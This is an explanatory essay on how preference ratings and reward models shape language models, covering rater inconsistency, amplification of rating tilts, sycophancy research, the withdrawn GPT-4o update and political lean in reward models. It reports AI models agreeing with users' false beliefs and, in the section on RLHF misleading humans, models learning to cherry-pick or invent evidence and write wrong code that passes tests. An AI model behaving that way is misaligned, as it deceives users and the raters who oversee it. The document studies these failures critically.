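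These 44 cases are weaker evidence than they look. Only four involved value-laden content. The classification also took the type of content into account, which partly guarantees the finding that every inconsistency over a greeting was a non-attitude. And some of the cases may not be repeat ratings over time. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study, participants scored two new replies from the same model at each later turn of a conversation, and the two replies may sometimes have been identical. One of the 44 cases is a thank-you reply that mentions tips on investing the user's money, and the same text is unlikely to have appeared word for word in two separate conversations. If both copies were on the screen together, scores of 100 and 50 are little evidence of whether the person's preferences lasted.

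### Do inconsistent raters lean one way?

Ghafouri and colleagues' most quoted result concerns what happens when inconsistent raters are removed. They grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and computed a ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency = variance of her scores within the theme / variance expected from the same number of her scores picked at random

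A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. Most raters averaged below 1, so their scores were not random. More consistent raters were also stricter. Those in the more consistent half scored requests 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than those in the less consistent half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't avoid it by hiring different kinds of people.

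According to the paper's abstract, filtering out inconsistent raters shifts mean ratings by over 13 points and flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Both figures seem to overstate the effect of filtering. The 13 points is the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by about half as much, or 6 to 7 points. The verdicts come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per request and counted the request as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from consistent raters flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts, and drawing only from inconsistent raters flipped 11. The reported 18.6% seems to combine the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. Removing the inconsistent raters alone changed about 11% of verdicts, which is still a lot for a decision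 that few developers would think to document.

It also isn't clear that the consistent raters were the better ones. Li and colleagues chose requests ranging from benign to plainly harmful. A rater who separates mild from serious requests about self-harm will have high variance within that theme, while one who scores anything about self-harm at 90 will have low variance. The second rater would count as more consistent and also be stricter, which might explain part of the correlation. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering on their measure would improve a reward model.

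Their results show that some ratings are unstable and that the instability can lean in one direction, but not that anyone was protecting a reputation. Consistency checks are poorly suited to detecting that motive, because a rater who always approves the respectable answer will pass them all. If a developer removes inconsistent raters, the remaining pool may contain a larger share of people who consistently report a norm they don't hold.

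### Choices that people don't remember making

Another experiment also suggests that many ratings rest on weak preferences. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 paid participants choose the better of two model answers and then explain their choice. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as their choice. Participants did not report 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none of their four. One participant had chosen a reasonable account of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant then saw the rejected answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

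Ratings may still be meaningful despite the 91% figure. The original choices may have been sensible, and participants could no longer see the two answers side by side when they explained them. Some of the explanations fitted the original answer better than the substitute. Nine participants never reported a swap during the task but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have worked it out late, or they may have noticed at the time and not wanted to say the page was wrong, which would be social desirability bias that the experiment wasn't designed to measure.

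Unsettled choices are also hard for a developer to spot. When Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's early comparisons and randomly reversed 10% of the labels, accuracy on a standard test fell by less than one percentage point. In the smaller of his two models, reversing 16% was enough to halve the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers. Reversing labels on close calls did far more damage than reversing the same number on clear ones. Choosing between a flat answer and a hedged one with the same facts is likely to be a close call for many raters.

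### Raters under strain

A rater's working conditions can also shape the preference she honestly reports. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose an audit for this effect. They suspect that people who spend long periods reading about abuse, violence or suicide begin to favour replies that validate the user's feelings immediately and put off practical advice. Their evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they acknowledge that little is known about people who compare answers.

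Their arithmetic is useful whatever the source of the shift. Let p₀ be the share of raters who would normally prefer an answer, f the fraction of ratings made under strain, and δ the change in preference that strain causes. The dataset then records:

p = p₀ + f · δ

If a fifth of ratings are affected and each is 15 percentage points more likely to favour the validating reply, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more ratings makes the estimate of 53% more precise but doesn't bring it back to 50%. Raters who work under shared conditions may also give correlated ratings, which makes the estimate less precise than it would be with the same number of independent raters. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, the data contain about as much information as ratings from 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured that correlation among preference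 raters, so the 0.1 is only illustrative.

The same reasoning applies to falsified preferences. Suppose 60 of 100 raters privately prefer the flat nuclear answer to the hedged one, but 15 of those 60 choose the hedged one for appearances. The recorded vote is then 55 to 45 for the hedged answer. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the hedged answer a lead of about 0.2, whereas the raters' private preferences would have given the flat answer a lead of about 0.4. Adding ten thousand more raters like these would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

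Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have published predictions and a plan, but no results. Their pilot would give 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral, to three successive training stages of Tulu 3, an open model, and measure how quickly and how often the replies validate the user. This would test their method of measurement, but it can't show that strain on raters caused the validation, because companies may deliberately train an assistant to be warm. The most direct test would check whether a rater's preferences change as she sees more distressing material, but that requires work histories that only developers and their contractors have.

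### The experiment that is missing

A limited search found no direct test of social desirability bias among people who compare answers for training; the closest work was on models. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) audits language models that label text for social scientists and describes three patterns of socially desirable labelling: leniency, overcorrection and neutrality. Social desirability bias therefore doesn't have to push every label in the same direction. Wu tested judge models and found that most kept an earlier choice when calmly told they had made the opposite one. Under explicit social pressure, the median model gave up its choice 91% of the time. Replacing human raters with judge models wouldn't obviously remove deference, but these results can't show how often human raters defer.

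The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers would write a direct answer and a hedged answer to each of perhaps 40 questions, matching the two for length and style. Half the questions would be sensitive but well settled by evidence, with some answers awkward for the left and others awkward for the right. The other half would be equally well settled but uncontroversial.

Before anyone rated the answers, independent labellers would mark which one was socially riskier to approve. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), a study of language models that stand in for survey respondents, used a similar procedure. Five people independently marked the socially undesirable option for each survey question, and the researchers fixed the labels before seeing any model output. Three of the five had helped write the paper, so a new experiment should use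 outsiders.

Researchers would then randomly assign raters to three groups, all with the same written criteria. They would tell the first group that a named reviewer will read their choices. The second group would rate through a system that cannot link choices to people. This is stricter than usual practice, since even PRISM links each score to a pseudonymous profile. The third group would predict which answer most other raters will choose. All three groups would repeat some items a week later.

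If ratings reflect belief, the named and anonymous groups should make similar choices. If raters are protecting their reputations, the anonymous group should approve the risky answers more often, but only on the sensitive questions, and the named group's choices should be closer to the third group's predictions. Raters without settled views would change their answers on repeated questions in both conditions. The researchers could separate obedience to the criteria from these other explanations by rerunning the study without the line that asks for balance.

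The study would need about 1,500 independent choices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 55% to 60% in approval of the flat answer. Anonymity might make people careless, but the dull questions would reveal this. It would not change the responses of Paulhus's self-deceivers, who would give the flattering answer even in private.

A list experiment could check whether ratings reflect what raters believe. Half the raters would see four harmless statements about assistants and report only how many they agree with. The other half would see the same four plus a fifth, such as "The assistant should simply have said that nuclear power is safer." The difference between the two groups' averages would estimate the share of raters who agree with the fifth statement, without any of them having to admit it.

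### Why it may matter less than it seems

Much of what raters compare has nothing to do with reputation. One program runs and another crashes, or one summary leaves out the main point. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that preferences are probably stable when one response is clearly better. The scores for "Hello" suggest that an easy subject isn't enough to make them stable, because two adequate greetings give a rater nothing to choose between. If most comparisons in a dataset involve clear differences, these problems affect only a minority, though the nuclear question is probably in that minority.

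The other defence is that a developer may want raters to defer to a shared norm. An assistant used by millions of people arguably shouldn't reflect the private tastes of a few dozen contractors, and a rater who sets hers aside is doing the job well. Deference can also make a model more accurate. If a rater believes a myth about vaccines but approves the correct answer because she knows what educated people think, her rating improves the dataset even though it doesn't reflect her belief.

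That works as long as the norm follows the evidence. On vaccines, the respectable answer and the accurate one are largely the same. But if a rater thinks it is respectable to sound undecided about nuclear safety, the same deference teaches the model to express doubt that the mortality figures don't support. A developer who wants both accuracy and acceptability could ask raters about each separately, instead of leaving each rater to weigh one against the other.

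## How does a small tilt in ratings become a large tilt in answers?

Preference optimisation can amplify a small tilt in ratings because it turns raters' votes into scores and shifts the model towards high-scoring answers. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer an answer that states outright that nuclear power is safer than coal, and 40 prefer one that doesn't. A model that copied the votes would endorse the conclusion in 60% of its answers. After preference optimisation, the model could endorse it in 7% of its answers or in 98%, depending on how strongly the optimisation favours high scores and what the model was already likely to write.

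### From votes to odds

Shapira and colleagues start from the formula for the optimal policy, in which training multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(β · r), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The reward gap is the average score of the answers that endorse a conclusion minus the average score of the rest. In the simplest case, every answer within a group has the same score, and the gap is the difference between the two groups' scores.

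The Bradley-Terry formula turns a 60–40 vote into a gap of ln 1.5, or 0.405. The odds of endorsement then change as follows:

odds after training = odds before × exp(β × reward gap)

With this gap, each unit of β multiplies the odds by 1.5. The table uses invented numbers to show the share of answers that endorse the conclusion.

| Before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |
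| 10% | 14% | 46% | 87% |
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |

A model that starts at 50% matches the raters' vote when β is 1. A higher β, meaning stronger training pressure, exaggerates the vote even though the raters are no more certain. At β = 5 the odds grow by a factor of 7.6 in every row, but a model that almost never endorsed the conclusion still rarely does. Two developers could therefore train on identical ratings and get very different assistants if pretraining and supervised tuning had left their models with different starting odds.

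It's hard to say which column is realistic. Shapira and colleagues used β between 1 and 100 in some of their calculations, but the same β has a larger effect when a reward model's scores are more spread out.

By the same formula, a few falsified preferences could change which answer a model gives more often. In the earlier example, 15 raters who hid their preference turned a private 60–40 majority for the flat nuclear answer into a recorded 55–45 vote for the hedged one. At β = 5, training on the private preferences would raise a model's share of flat answers from 50% to 88%, whereas training on the recorded vote would lower it to 27%.

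### Traits that come along with approval

The first theorem that Shapira and colleagues prove covers any trait an answer can have. Let g(x, y) equal 1 if answer y has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

share after − share before = Cov(g, exp(β · r)) / Z(x)

Cov is the covariance under the base policy. It is positive when answers with the trait tend to have larger weights exp(β · r) than answers without it. The rescaling factor Z(x) is always positive, so a trait becomes more common exactly when this covariance is positive. Shapira and colleagues apply the theorem to agreement with a user's false belief, but it also applies to length, mentions of goblins, or endorsing a conclusion about nuclear power.

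Raters don't need to care about the trait, or even notice it. Endorsement will rise if the flat nuclear answers happen to be shorter than the others and raters like short answers, and it may fall if the hedged answers are more polite. So a developer who sees her model drift towards a conclusion can't infer that raters approved of it.

For a yes-or-no trait, the covariance can be written in a more useful form:

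share after − share before = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

Here p is the share of answers that had the trait before training, m₁ is the average of exp(β · r) among those answers, and m₀ is the average among the rest. The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1%. Training therefore moves a model most on questions it answers inconsistently. A model that always gives the same boiling point for water will barely change that answer. Training probably changes answers to contested questions more, since the pretraining text contains arguments for several answers.

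When β is small, the change is approximately β · p(1 − p) · reward gap. For the 60–40 vote, with an even starting split and β = 1, this gives a rise of 10 points, in line with the table. At β = 5 it gives a rise of 51 points, from 50% to an impossible 101%, so the approximation is useful only when the pressure is weak.

### When the average score points the wrong way

Under strong pressure, an answer's lead over its closest competitor matters more than group averages do. The earlier vote among flat, hedged and evasive answers shows how this happens. The fitted reward model scored the hedged answer about 0.3 above the flat one and the evasive answer about 1.2 below it. The evasive answer drags down the average of the two answers that don't endorse the conclusion, so the reward gap favours endorsement by nearly 0.5. But if the base policy gives each answer a third of the time, training has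 this effect:

| Answer | Before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 33% | 38% | 18% | 5% |
| Hedged | 33% | 51% | 82% | 95% |
| Evasive | 33% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

Weak pressure mainly removes evasive answers, so the hedged and flat answers both become more common. Strong pressure then favours the hedged answer over the flat one. Endorsement rises a little and then collapses, although the reward model hasn't changed. Shapira and colleagues prove the general point with a similar construction, in which a rare answer with a very high score reverses the direction of the drift as β grows.

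### Rare, strong disapproval

To trace a reward gap back to the raters, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one answer has the trait and the other doesn't. If P is the share of raters who choose the answer with the trait, their bias statistic is:

B = average over mixed pairs of log[P / (1 − P)]

When the Bradley-Terry formula fits the votes exactly, B equals the reward gap. Log-odds give lopsided votes a lot of influence, so B can be negative even when endorsing answers win most comparisons. Suppose endorsing answers win nine mixed pairs by 60 to 40 and lose a tenth pair by 1 to 99. They win 54% of the votes overall, but each win contributes 0.405 and the loss contributes −4.595, so the average is about −0.09.

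The effect on the trained model depends on which answer caused the lopsided loss. Suppose one endorsing answer in ten calls opponents of nuclear power idiots, and almost every rater rejects it. At β = 1, training nearly eliminates that answer but favours the other endorsing answers, so endorsement rises from 50% to about 57%. Endorsement falls only if β is below about 0.1, and then by less than 0.1 percentage points. If instead the loss occurred because one non-endorsing answer in ten is superb, perhaps because it sets out the mortality figures and lets the reader judge, the model shifts heavily towards that answer and endorsement falls to about 9%.

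The average log-odds are identical in the two cases. Raters who harshly punish a few offensive endorsements of a conclusion may just teach a model to endorse it politely. They discourage endorsement itself only when they strongly prefer an answer that doesn't endorse the conclusion.

Real votes won't fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and then B and the reward gap can even have opposite signs. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers where B is 0.316 and the gap is −0.066. They also prove a lower limit on the gap:

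reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the average error in the predicted vote shares for mixed pairs, and both the actual and the predicted shares must lie between δ and 1 − δ. If no share is more lopsided than 90 to 10 and the average error is 2 percentage points, the formula subtracts about 0.22. A 60 to 40 tilt is then large enough to guarantee a gap in the same direction, but a 55 to 45 tilt is not.

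### Picking the best of several answers

A developer can also apply a reward model without further training. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers to a prompt and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. Shapira and colleagues show that this changes the share of answers with a trait by N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where g is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and U is the fraction of the language model's answers that score no higher than that answer.

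Picking the highest-scoring of four answers depends only on the order of their scores. If every endorsing answer scored even slightly higher than every other answer, this selection would raise endorsement from 50% to 94%. From a base rate of 1%, endorsement would reach only about 4%, because most batches of four would contain no endorsing answer.

Shapira and colleagues used best-of-N selection to test their theory. They added a user's mistaken suggestion to questions with checkable answers, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure" after a question about whether muscle can turn into fat. In other prompts, the user challenged a correct answer by asking "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user's position and 64 with instructions to put accuracy first. They then scored all 128 with public reward models.

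The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The figure was similar for three reward models of quite different sizes, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user asked "Are you sure?" The researchers then split the prompts by whether agreeing answers scored higher on average, and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a separate model. As N grew, sycophantic answers became more common on prompts where agreeing answers scored higher and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

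The prediction was fairly easy to get right because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers. The less obvious result is that a gap measured on one set of answers carried over to answers from a different model. The 30–40% figure is hard to interpret because the instruction to support the user may also have produced a warmer style, and Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or sentiment. Not every prompt contained a false belief, either. In one prompt, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue.

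The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but an existing model trained with reinforcement learning was still more sycophantic overall than the version it started from. Shapira and colleagues didn't train that model, so the comparison can't show that the measured gaps caused the increase.

### What the theory leaves out

Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty that would cancel the drift. They idealise the reward model as the Borda theorem does, and they assume that training reaches the exact optimum, whereas real training stops earlier.

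The equations also treat each prompt separately. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a habit it learns on some questions can spread to others where the reward gap has the opposite sign, much as the goblins spread.

An experiment on judge models gives some idea of how fast a tilt grows in practice. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for 20 values such as supportiveness and empathy. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, but the supportiveness rubric gave credit to answers that "validate" the user's views. The social harmony rubric called for answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model with that value's rubric and another with a rubric for the opposite value.

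The study measured inappropriate agreement, defined as validating something the user said when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. The difference between the two sets of models grew steadily during training.

| Training step | Difference in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 points |
| 250 | 1.1 points |
| 500 | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points |

By the end, all 20 pairs differed in the expected direction. But the averages were 39.9% and 36.9%, against 37.9% with a neutral rubric, a much smaller difference than the jump from 50% to 88% in the invented example. A thousand steps on a 3-billion-parameter model may be too little training to show the full effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had also chosen the values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The experiment supports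 the claim that training amplifies a tilt, but not the large shifts the formula can produce.

### Do people reward agreement?

Sycophancy is a useful test case because a researcher can set what the user believes and check whether that belief is true. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in five assistants of the time (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and when a user credited a poem to the wrong poet, they often repeated the error in their analysis. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answers.

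To see whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's early helpfulness data and had GPT-4 label the answers for 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices, holding the others constant. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted those choices, though raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

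In the idealised formula, a 56–44 preference for a trait raises the trait's share of answers from 50% to 77% at β = 5 and to 92% at β = 10.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues re-examined the question using three datasets and tried to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. They used a judge model to rate how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The two answers most often tied on agreement. When they differed, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in Anthropic's data and in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on answers to their own questions. In Community Alignment, a dataset built to capture diverse values across five countries, the figure was about 52%.

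The 59% is close to the hypothetical 60–40 vote, but much of it comes from cases where the user was right. When users made valid factual claims, raters in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable answer 14 to 15 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, raters still preferred the more agreeable answer by 23 points in Chatbot Arena, but by only 3 points in Anthropic's data, and in Community Alignment they preferred the less agreeable answer by 2 points.

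Not everyone likes flattery in every setting, but a reward model can learn to overrate agreement even from sensible ratings. If users are usually right, answers that agree with them will usually be better, and the model may learn to reward agreement itself, even when a user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train any models on the three datasets to test it.

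Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy gets worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because a user who holds a misconception may prefer an answer that repeats it. The Chatbot Arena result fits this conjecture but doesn't confirm it, because the datasets differ in too many other ways.

### Reward models on common misconceptions

Sharma and colleagues also tested Claude 2's reward model, which had learned from both human and AI judgments. They collected 266 misconceptions and compared the model's scores for answers that agreed with the mistaken user and answers that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answer scored higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored lower than a correction that explained the error, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45% of the time.

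The 95% figure probably reflects differences in detail as much as differences in truth. The researchers selected each agreeing answer as the best-scoring of 4,096 attempts, while the bare corrections gave no explanation. The 45% figure is more troubling because both answers included explanations.

During reinforcement learning with this reward model, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model for best-of-N selection on an earlier model, that model repeated fewer of the user's mistakes and its answers depended less on the user's guess. They also found sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, so raters' comparisons can't be its only source.

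Another of their tests shows how much the selected answer depends on what the model already writes. They instructed a model to be sycophantic, had it produce 4,096 answers about each misconception and kept the highest-scoring one. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers chosen by the Claude 2 reward model were sycophantic. The figure was still about 25% with an ideal scorer that always ranked truthful answers above sycophantic ones, presumably because the model had produced no truthful answer for those misconceptions.

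### How the GPT-4o update went wrong

The withdrawn GPT-4o update is the best-known case of users' approval making a deployed model worse. Besides a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the update included better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI said that each change looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal.

A weighted sum of scores can produce that result even when no signal is faulty by itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores agreeing with a false belief 0.4 lower than correcting it, while the thumbs signal scores agreeing 0.6 higher. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, agreeing scores 0.2 lower overall and training reduces sycophancy. If it has half the weight, agreeing scores 0.1 higher and training increases sycophancy. OpenAI's accounts don't give the actual weights.

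The thumbs data had some value because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a user who clicks right after reading an answer can judge how it felt more easily than whether it was good advice. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and described the resulting answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

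The user trial that persuaded OpenAI to launch had a related weakness. It measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to win users' approval could be expected to do well. OpenAI's other evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. The release finished on a Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage before the withdrawal.

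This was not a controlled experiment, and OpenAI has not shown how much of the change came from the thumbs signal. It reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that personal context can increase inappropriate agreement without any new training. Across 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised such agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21 points for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were synthetic and the questions were designed to invite agreement, so these figures don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

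### Learning to convince the rater

Approval can also rise when a model gets better at making wrong answers look right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. They then gave people 3 minutes to judge an answer about a passage and 10 minutes to judge a program, and paid them more for correct judgments.

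After the models were trained, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers, depending on the set-up, but the answers were barely more accurate. People also missed more errors. In one version of the reading task, they accepted 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% afterwards. On the programming task, that share rose by 18 points. The reading model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, while the programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed simple tests despite being wrong.

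Wen and colleagues presented this as a result of standard training practice, but researchers who later examined the code disputed that. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments), but the model received fewer than 500 of them during training, so it usually lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model received only the question, the options and the model's argument, without any of the passage, so it could hardly do more than score how persuasive the argument sounded. In the programming task, about 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short.

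The critics repeated one version of the reading experiment with the full passages, and accuracy rose along with the reward. But they had also switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. When they cut the passages again in this new set-up, accuracy dropped sharply, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The missing text was a serious problem, but it may not explain the whole original result. The critics also didn't repeat the tests with human judges.

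The original team replied that cutting long texts is common in training, and that withholding the passage from the reward model simulates people who don't have time to read it. The second point is reasonable, since many raters judge claims they can't check. But it doesn't justify training a model on questions it can't answer, because bluffing is then almost the only way to earn a higher score. The experiment is decent evidence that models can learn to bluff under those conditions, but weak evidence about how much they learn to do so in ordinary training.

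A rater without mortality figures is much like the reward model without the passage. She can judge how well a nuclear answer is argued, but not whether it is right. She might favour the flat answer if she finds confidence convincing, or the hedged one if she associates caution with expertise.

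## Which opinions do reward models score highly?

A reward model returns a score for any text, and normally the same score each time, so a researcher can learn which conclusions it scores highly by testing them directly. She could give a public reward model the question about nuclear power and coal with the flat, hedged and evasive answers in turn, and compare the three scores. An assistant asked for its opinion, by contrast, may decline or give a reply that fits none of the options on a survey form. The reward model's scores also show what training with it will encourage, before the assistant's other training obscures the effect.

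The method is limited because most audits score short statements or single words, whereas assistants write paragraphs with reasons and qualifications. A reward model could score the bare claim that nuclear power is safer below the opposite claim, yet give a well-argued paragraph for the claim a higher score than one against it. A high score also has no effect on training if the base policy would never write the text.

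Public reward models are also only stand-ins for the ones behind commercial assistants. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that no major laboratory had openly released a reward model. Auditors have mostly worked with models from academic groups, smaller companies and open-source projects.

### Pairs of political statements

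Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) seem to have been the first to test reward models for political lean, in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. To build their dataset, TwinViews-13k, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning position on the same topic, and told it to keep the two similar in style and length. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that investing in clean energy will create jobs and a more sustainable future, and the right-leaning statement is that clean energy subsidies distort the market and waste taxpayers' money.

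Fulay and colleagues scored the statements with three public reward models trained on standard preference datasets. All three gave left-leaning statements a higher average score than right-leaning ones. The gap was wider in larger models, but the models were trained on different data, so size may not be the cause.

The models' political lean varied a lot by topic. The researchers fitted a regression with a general left-right difference and an adjustment for each topic, which add up to the lean on that topic. On climate change, right-leaning statements scored about 1.37 points lower than left-leaning ones. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds for these scores, about 80% of raters would choose the left-leaning statement. On taxation, right-leaning statements scored about 0.13 points higher, so by the same formula about 53% of raters would choose the right-leaning one. The two estimates added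 to get that 0.13 have standard errors of 0.14 and 0.18, so the models may have had no real lean on taxes.

These figures pool models that score on different scales, so a model with widely spread scores affects them more. They still show that a single figure for "political bias" would be misleading, because the same reward models strongly favoured one side on climate and neither side on tax.

### Opinion or tone?

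The two clean energy statements differ in tone as well as politics. The left-leaning one is cheerful about benefits, while the right-leaning one is a complaint about waste. A reward model with no political lean that gave higher scores to optimistic text would also favour the left-leaning statement. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote both statements, which adds to the problem because a model tuned on people's preferences may write one side more appealingly than the other.

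There is good evidence that tone affects scores. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, developed a way to measure what a reward model has learned from its training data. They took 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's early data and had GPT-4 Turbo mark each conversation for 19 features, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, eloquence and positive sentiment. They then fitted this equation:

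score = baseline for the prompt + sum of (imprint of each feature that is present) + error

A feature's "imprint" is the number of points it adds to an answer's score when the other features stay the same. Revel and colleagues compared two versions of a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project that also made one of the three models in the TwinViews test. The first version was trained on three datasets, and the second on those three plus Anthropic's comparisons. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the first version to 2.09 in the second, while that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The second version also penalised answers where the assistant presented itself as human, which fits Anthropic's instruction that the assistant should not claim a life of its own.

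Positive sentiment was among the features with the largest imprints. When the researchers rewrote conversations in a more positive tone, the reward model was more likely to disagree with the raters' choices. Tone could therefore account for some of the TwinViews result, but measuring how much would require rewriting the pairs. Adding a feature for "endorses this conclusion" to the regression would help estimate the effect of the conclusion with tone held constant.

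SEAL also measures how much of the raters' judgement a reward model fails to learn. Training on Anthropic's comparisons raised the model's agreement with the raters from 57% to 74% of pairs. Revel and colleagues call the remaining 26% "alignment resistance". This includes the 8% of pairs that the model ranked as the raters did before training but not afterwards.

Some of those ratings were probably mistakes or close calls. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters 86% of the time when both versions did, but only 34% of the time when both versions disagreed with them. The raters may instead have noticed something that all three models did not detect. Either way, an auditor can't assume that a reward model leans the same way as its raters.

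### A lean without preference ratings

Fulay and colleagues also trained reward models on facts alone, without human preference comparisons, to score true answers above false ones. They used four datasets: common misconceptions, claims about people and things from Wikipedia, school-style science questions, and simple truths and falsehoods written by language models. They trained three sizes of model on each dataset, and in eleven of the twelve combinations, left-leaning statements scored higher on average than right-leaning ones.

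The researchers tested two explanations for the lean. The first was that political content had slipped into the training data. They found such content in about 2% of the misconceptions dataset and less than 1% of the others, but the lean remained after they removed it. The second was that false statements and right-wing statements share some feature of style, such as more frequent use of "not". To test this, they trained a simple model that uses only sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar lean on the dataset of simple truths and falsehoods, so style may explain the result there. On the other three datasets, its lean was not clearly related to that of the larger models.

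The results by topic don't fit well with a third explanation, that left-wing statements are more often true. The table gives the average score of right-wing statements minus that of left-wing ones, from the same regressions. The columns use different scales, so only the signs and the order within each column are meaningful.

| Topic | Public reward models | Models trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
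| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The models trained on facts leaned further left on labour unions, where the disagreement is largely about values, than on climate change, where the science is well established and one side's statements more often dispute it. They leaned right on the death penalty. If accuracy explained the lean to the left, it should have been strongest on climate change. This isn't decisive, because the researchers had removed questions about climate from the training data. But many TwinViews statements are about what people should do, and scientific facts can't make one statement in such a pair true and the other false.

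Some of the lean may predate any rating and come from the language models that the researchers used to build their reward models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that public reward models differ in their values according to their base model.

### Matching scores to survey answers

Yang compared reward models' scores with the opinions of real people. The main test used 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, on subjects from politics and science to personal relationships. One question, for example, asks how likely it is that robots or computers will do the respondent's type of work within 30 years. Yang scored every answer option with seven reward models and converted the scores into percentages:

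share of an option = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all options

With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Yang then measured how far these percentages were from the actual answers of 60 demographic groups. An alignment of 1 means the two distributions are identical, and 0 means they are as far apart as possible.

The overall level of alignment depended mostly on the reward model. In a second test, on the PRISM conversations, alignment with all participants together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But in the Pew test, the seven models tended to rank the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would be an identical order. The models aligned best with people from the American South with less formal education. People earning under $30,000 a year and those who chose "Other" as their political party also ranked high. Groups with more extreme political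 ideologies and some religious groups ranked low.

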